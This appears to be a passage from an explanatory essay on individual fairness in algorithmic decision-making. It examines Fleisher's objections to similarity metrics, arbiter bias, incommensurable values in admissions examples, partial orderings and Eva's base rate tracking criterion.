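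There is less direct evidence about judgments of fairness. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of research on paid online workers, cites a study in which sexist workers were less likely to report gender bias in image search results. Gillen and colleagues assume that their arbiter does not overlook unfair treatment in this way. *Whose Preferences?* (2024) was the first to study how annotators' demographics affect their judgments of individual fairness, and it also examines the effects on classifiers trained on those judgments.

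Measuring how often people agree can't show whether their judgments are biased. In *Measuring Fairness of Text Classifiers via Prediction Sensitivity* (2022), three annotators judged whether gender had influenced a model's predictions. Their agreement scored 0.43 on one set of texts and 0.47 on another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators differed, but even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that they were right, because people with the same prejudice would also agree.

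A better test is to change the applicant's race and see whether the arbiters' answers change. Fleisher knew of no explicit discussion of implicit bias in the research on learning metrics, but Ilvento had proposed such a check. The system asks an arbiter whether a sensitive feature should affect a judgment. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same case with that information removed or altered. This can detect a bias that all the arbiters share, because it compares two versions of a case rather than two arbiters. Ilvento says it isn't a complete solution, partly because it's probably impossible to remove every clue to race or gender. The check also doesn't apply in cases like Affirmative Action, where the arbiters think race should count.

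### What does a "ground truth" metric assume?

In May 2026, Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, published a method that uses only the easier kind of question and allows arbiters to make mistakes. Each arbiter says whether person i is more similar to j or to k. The probability of answering k is

1 / (1 + exp(−[d²(i, j) − d²(i, k)]))

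If j and k are equally far from i, the arbiter is equally likely to pick either. If the squared distances are 2 and 1, the arbiter picks the closer person about 73% of the time, and if they are 4 and 1, about 95%. The method looks for the metric that makes the arbiter's answers most probable. It assumes the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance, which is like ordinary straight-line distance but gives different weights to different features and their combinations.

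The main theorem is that, under certain conditions on the data, the estimate approaches the true metric as the number of people and the number of computing steps grow. In the tests, fairness measured with the estimated metric differed by at most 0.6% from fairness measured with the true one. But the researchers simulated the answers in these tests instead of asking people. Even when they used real records about employment, credit card debt and diabetes, they generated a "true" metric at random and derived the answers from it.

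The "ground truth" in the theorem is whichever metric produced the answers. If all the arbiters put too much weight on race, that metric will too, and the method will recover it. Asking more questions of the same kind can't reveal the error, because unprejudiced people who thought race deserved this weight would give the same answers with the same probabilities. The theorem helps remove random mistakes, but it assumes that the arbiters are right on the whole.

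An error bound proved by Mukherjee and colleagues illustrates this limit. One term in the bound shrinks as the data grow, but another, which comes from matching people who differ in relevant ways, does not. That second term has nothing to do with prejudice, but more data wouldn't remove prejudice either.

### Can group criteria catch the bias?

Fleisher recommends pairing individual fairness with group criteria. An auditor can compare admission rates without asking any arbiter about similarity. If the arbiters have overstated every distance between Black and white applicants by 0.2, no single pair may look suspicious, but a large gap in admission rates will. Some people affected by these systems seem to want both individual and group fairness. *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026) cites earlier studies in which affected people stressed individual fairness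 or a combination of the two, while experts relied on group measures.

The combined method of Dwork and colleagues suits this problem well. It adds statistical parity and relaxes the Lipschitz condition between groups. They say that relaxing the condition makes sense when information about distances is less reliable between groups than within them, as it would be if the arbiters were prejudiced against one group.

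Fleisher says that group criteria are less prone to implicit bias than learned metrics, but not immune. They also protect only the groups that an auditor thinks to check. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertiser who targets minority members likely to want a product and majority members very unlikely to want it. Both groups see the ad at the same rate, but the advertiser has chosen different kinds of people from each. Similarly, a metric that is biased against older Black women could pass separate checks for race, sex and age.

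The auditor must also choose a criterion, and in Discriminatory Admissions the verdict can depend on which one. Suppose that, among the applicants the system selects, the same share of Black and white students succeed. The system then passes the kind of test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, but it fails statistical parity. To decide which result matters, the auditor has to judge whether a university may penalize Black applicants for a disadvantage that racism created. The person who built the metric had to make the same judgment.

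## Can the similarity of two people be expressed as one number?

Fleisher's last objection is that a college's arbiters may be unable to build a similarity metric even if they have no prejudices and agree about which differences between applicants it is fair to consider. The metric has to combine everything relevant about two people into a single number, but Fleisher argues that some moral values are incommensurable. They have no common measure, so nobody can trade one off against another at a predictable rate. Philosophers originally raised this point against treating money as the measure of all value.

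### Why $20 doesn't settle Adele's choice

Fleisher's first example is Adele, who has just finished her PhD. She can relieve suffering at a charity, or teach and do research as an assistant professor. She values both and can't decide. Joseph then offers her $20 if she becomes a professor. It seems reasonable for Adele to remain undecided, even though she would rather be a professor with the $20 than without it.

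Philosophers call this pattern insensitivity to sweetening. If the jobs had been exactly equally good, the $20 would have made the professorship better than the charity job. So if Adele is right to remain undecided, the jobs weren't equally good, even though neither was better.

No set of numbers can represent Adele's preferences. Let u(job) measure how much she values a job. If she has no preference between two jobs, they must have the same number, because a larger number would mean she prefers that job. She has no preference between the charity job and the professorship, with or without the extra $20, so u(charity) = u(professor) and u(charity) = u(professor + $20). It follows that u(professor) = u(professor + $20), but she prefers the professorship with the money, so its number should be larger.

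The trouble doesn't arise merely because charity and scholarship are different kinds of good. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a shopper can be exactly indifferent between 3 apples with 4 oranges and 1 apple with 7 oranges. One extra orange would then settle the choice.

Philosophers disagree about how to explain cases like Adele's. Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. John Broome thinks that comparability is vague, so it is indeterminate how the two jobs compare. Fleisher doesn't need to choose between these accounts, because on both of them the jobs have no exact places on a common scale.

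Fleisher does need a third view, epistemicism, to be wrong. Epistemicists hold that one job is better, or that the two are exactly equal, and that Adele just doesn't know which. Wang calls this a minority position and rejects it, using Sartre's example of a student who must choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. The choice would seem hard even if the student could foresee exactly what each option would achieve. But Fleisher partly invites the epistemicist reading by describing Adele as "uncertain which choice would be better". If epistemicists are right, a correct similarity metric may exist, and the arbiters only have to find it.

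### Bridget, Claire and the ideal student

Fleisher's second example, Hard Admissions Choice, applies the idea to college admissions. Bridget and Claire both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won several science competitions. The admissions committee cares about student success, intellectual achievement, a nurturing community and diversity, and it is undecided between them after its first meeting. Before the next meeting, Claire retakes the SAT and scores 1320. Fleisher thinks it can still be rational and permissible for the committee to be undecided.

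Now add a third applicant, Alice, who is the ideal student, so that an applicant's distance from Alice measures how far they fall short of the ideal. Write Claire+ for Claire with her new score. Fleisher makes three claims about the distances:

- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire), because the committee can't decide between Bridget and Claire.
- d(Alice, Bridget) = d(Alice, Claire+), because the new score doesn't sway the committee.
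- d(Alice, Claire+) < d(Alice, Claire), because Claire's application is clearly better than it was.

Call the distances of Bridget, Claire and Claire+ from Alice x, y and z. Then x = z < y = x, so x is less than itself, which is impossible. (The poster that Fleisher made for the conference prints the third claim the wrong way round, as if the higher score moved Claire away from the ideal.)

The derivation doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it applies to any method that gives each pair of people a number, including Bechavod, Jung and Wu's, which doesn't require a proper metric.

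### Does indecision make the distances equal?

This derivation faces an objection that nobody seems to have published. Adele's case was supposed to show that having no preference between two options doesn't make them equally good. Yet the first two claims about Alice depend on inferring equal distances from the committee's lack of a preference. Fleisher can justify this inference if the metric has to represent the committee's preferences, since numbers can represent the lack of a preference only as equality. But individual fairness doesn't obviously require the metric to do this.

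Dwork and colleagues write that a metric "need not determine (or even suggest)" a particular way of classifying people. In their example, an advertiser who wants customers with good credit and one who wants customers with bad credit can use the same metric. They add that a credit score looks like a measure of quality, but this interpretation is no longer clear when a metric covers several attributes.

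Fleisher says that the argument doesn't need Alice to be the ideal student, but it seems to depend heavily on that assumption. If Alice's record were instead the same as Bridget's, down to the volunteering, Bridget's distance from Alice would be 0, and nobody would infer from the committee's indecision that Claire's distance was 0 too.

Even with an ideal Alice, consistent distances are easy to find. Suppose Bridget is 0.20 from Alice, Claire is 0.21 and Claire+ is 0.19. Suppose also that Bridget is 0.05 from both Claire and Claire+, who are 0.02 from each other. These numbers obey the triangle inequality. If Alice is certain to get in, the Lipschitz condition requires a chance of at least 0.80 for Bridget, 0.79 for Claire and 0.81 for Claire+. The college can give all three a chance of 0.85. It can also favour Bridget over Claire+, or Claire+ over Bridget, by up to 0.05.

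Fleisher could answer that these numbers are consistent but inaccurate. They imply that Bridget is closer to the ideal than Claire and further from it than Claire+, and the committee's values support neither comparison. This objection is fair if the metric is supposed to measure how similar people really are. A defender of the metric could reply that the numbers only set limits on unequal treatment, but would then need a reason for choosing one limit over another.

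The choice of limit can matter a lot. Suppose the college has one place left, and it must go to Bridget or Claire. If they are 0.05 apart, their chances must both lie between 0.475 and 0.525, so the committee has to do something close to tossing a coin. If they are 1 apart, it can just pick one. Wang notes that tossing a coin often seems inappropriate when a hard choice is also a serious one. The committee's values don't determine which distance is right, so a weaker form of Fleisher's objection survives, namely that consistent metrics exist but nothing makes one of them correct.

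*It Simply Does Not Add Up*, a philosophy paper about similarity in general, argues that there is no good way to combine all the respects in which things are alike or different into one overall similarity. Dwork and colleagues limit the metric to a single task, which leaves fewer respects to combine, but the admissions committee still has four values to weigh.

The defence of the metric also depends on the Lipschitz condition setting only an upper limit. Ilvento observes that an estimated metric can reverse the arbiters' judgments about who is closer to whom without violating individual fairness, but thinks that treating dissimilar people dissimilarly may often be just as important. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, formulates a stronger condition of this kind, which requires D to equal d. If Alice were certain to get in, the distances above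 would then fix the chances of admission at 0.80 for Bridget, 0.79 for Claire and 0.81 for Claire+, so the college would have to prefer Bridget to Claire, and Claire+ to Bridget. Fleisher's objection would apply in full to that condition.

### Values that come in grades

Few writers have discussed the objection. Räz mentions it and sets it aside. Sahlgren and Laitinen discuss it at more length in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, where they distinguish how similar two people's records are from how similar the people are in the respects that matter for fairness. Claire's new score changes her record, but it may not change how similar she is to Bridget in those respects.

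One account they consider is Nien-hê Hsieh's view that some values are "clumpy". Grades work this way, since two essays that both earn an A count as equally good even if one is slightly better written. If merit as an applicant is clumpy, Claire and Claire+ may count as equal. Fleisher's third claim is then false, and all three applicants can be the same distance from Alice.

This avoids the contradiction, but somebody has to decide how wide the clumps are. If a boundary fell at 1310, the extra 20 points would settle the committee's choice after all.

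### Can individual fairness do without the number?

Fleisher considers two possible solutions. One is to borrow from decision theories that allow options to be on a par. These theories have their own problem, which a variation on Adele's case illustrates. Suppose a coin toss has put the charity's contract in one envelope and the university's in another, and Joseph adds $20 to the left envelope. Adele is sure that neither envelope is better, whichever job is on the left. But the left envelope gives her the same chance of each job as the right one, plus $20, so it seems she should take it.

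A theory that requires her to do so violates a plausible principle that the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield calls Link, which says that if you are rationally certain that neither of two options will bring about more value than the other, you aren't required to choose either one. Fleisher mentions a theory called deferentialism that may be consistent with Link, but says it is unclear how to use it to build a similarity metric.

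The other option is to replace the metric with a partial ordering, which ranks some people and leaves others unranked. Fleisher finds this promising but sees two problems. A ranking doesn't show how large the differences are, so it puts weaker limits on unequal treatment. It would also have to rank Bridget, Claire and Claire+ as tied, which is a distortion because Claire+ is better than Claire.

The claim about the second drawback seems mistaken. A partial ordering can put Claire+ above Claire and leave Bridget unranked against both. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2019) had already presented a method that allows this when Fleisher wrote. People look at pairs of individuals and say whether the two must receive the same treatment, one must do at least as well as the other, or there is no constraint. Their answers need not be consistent with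 each other or fit any metric. An algorithm then looks for the most accurate classifier that keeps violations below a chosen level. The researchers tried the method with 43 people's answers about defendants in the COMPAS data and found that their ideas of fairness varied a great deal.

The first drawback Fleisher identifies does apply to this method. If an arbiter sets no constraint between Bridget and Claire, the college may give one a 100% chance of admission and the other no chance. That may be acceptable when the choice really is hard, but arbiters could also use "no constraint" for pairs they merely find awkward to compare.

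A computer could produce a partial ordering without arbiters by scoring each value separately. It would rank one applicant above another only if she did at least as well on every score and better on at least one. This method also puts Claire+ above Claire and leaves Bridget unranked, but it leaves too many other pairs unranked. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so the method can't rank them.

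*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) proposes ranking people only within their own group, because arbiters find it hard to compare people from very different groups. It then treats people with the same relative rank in different groups as similar, for example those in the top tenth of each. A college could rank volunteers among volunteers and young scientists among young scientists. But this assumes that the top tenths of both groups deserve the same treatment, a comparison the committee was unable to make.

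### Do group criteria escape the problem?

Fleisher doesn't think incommensurable values are a problem for every approach to fairness, though a defender of individual fairness might say so. An auditor who compares admission rates or error rates only needs to know which groups Bridget and Claire belong to, not how similar they are. Determining group membership can be difficult, particularly for socially constructed categories such as race, but that is a separate problem from measuring similarity.

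This seems right about applying a group criterion. A college that minimizes an expected loss must still put numbers on admitting Bridget and on admitting Claire, but Fleisher's point is that the test of fairness doesn't use those numbers. It may not be right about choosing a group criterion. Sahlgren and Laitinen report Bryce Goodman's view that some rival criteria are neither better nor worse than one another, nor equally good. They don't fully accept this, because further argument might show which criterion fairness requires. If Goodman is right, though, the auditor faces a hard choice like the committee's, but makes it once for the whole system instead of once for every pair of applicants.

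### Eva's alternative: base rate tracking

Eva also prefers group criteria, but for a reason unrelated to incommensurable values. Eva argues that there is no principled way to determine how similar two individuals are. Suppose we let a second algorithm find the traits that best predict the outcome, and count people as similar if they share those traits. We then need to know that the second algorithm is fair. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and so on. If we use some other test, it is unclear why we shouldn't use it on the first algorithm. Equally accurate algorithms may also pick out different traits and so produce different metrics.

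Dwork and colleagues suggest letting people help choose the metric that applies to them. Eva replies that many people would be indifferent between metrics, and that an optimistic member of a minority might choose one that can't detect racial bias. Eva also repeats Fleisher's worry about arbiters' prejudices.

Eva's solution is to compare groups by their base rates. The criterion, base rate tracking, requires that

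average score of group 1 − average score of group 2 = base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 2

The base rates of Black and white defendants in the Broward County data differ by 12 percentage points, so under this criterion a fair tool's average risk scores for the two groups would differ by the same amount. The gap in scores can be neither larger nor smaller than the gap in base rates. The requirement that it be no larger is a version of the Lipschitz condition for groups.

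Base rate tracking is much easier to apply than individual fairness, but it misses some unfairness within groups. If a lender swaps the scores of a well-qualified and a poorly qualified member of the same group, the group's average stays the same. Eva concedes this and recommends adding other group criteria, such as equal error rates. These would probably expose the swaps if there were many, but a single swap would barely change the error rates, even though it could plainly violate the Lipschitz condition under a good metric.

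The criterion also requires scores to reflect base rates even when injustice produced them. In Discriminatory Admissions, it would require lower average scores for Black applicants, because racism makes them less likely to succeed. Eva responds that a prediction can be fair even if it describes an unfair world, and that a university could still give preference to disadvantaged applicants in its decisions. On this view, the test leaves out much of what people care about in admissions.

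Base rate tracking would not help the committee compare Bridget and Claire either. It requires a single trait to predict, such as graduating, but the committee also cares about intellectual achievement, community and diversity. A college could check its predictions of graduation against the base rates and still have no way to weigh Claire's science prizes against Bridget's volunteering.
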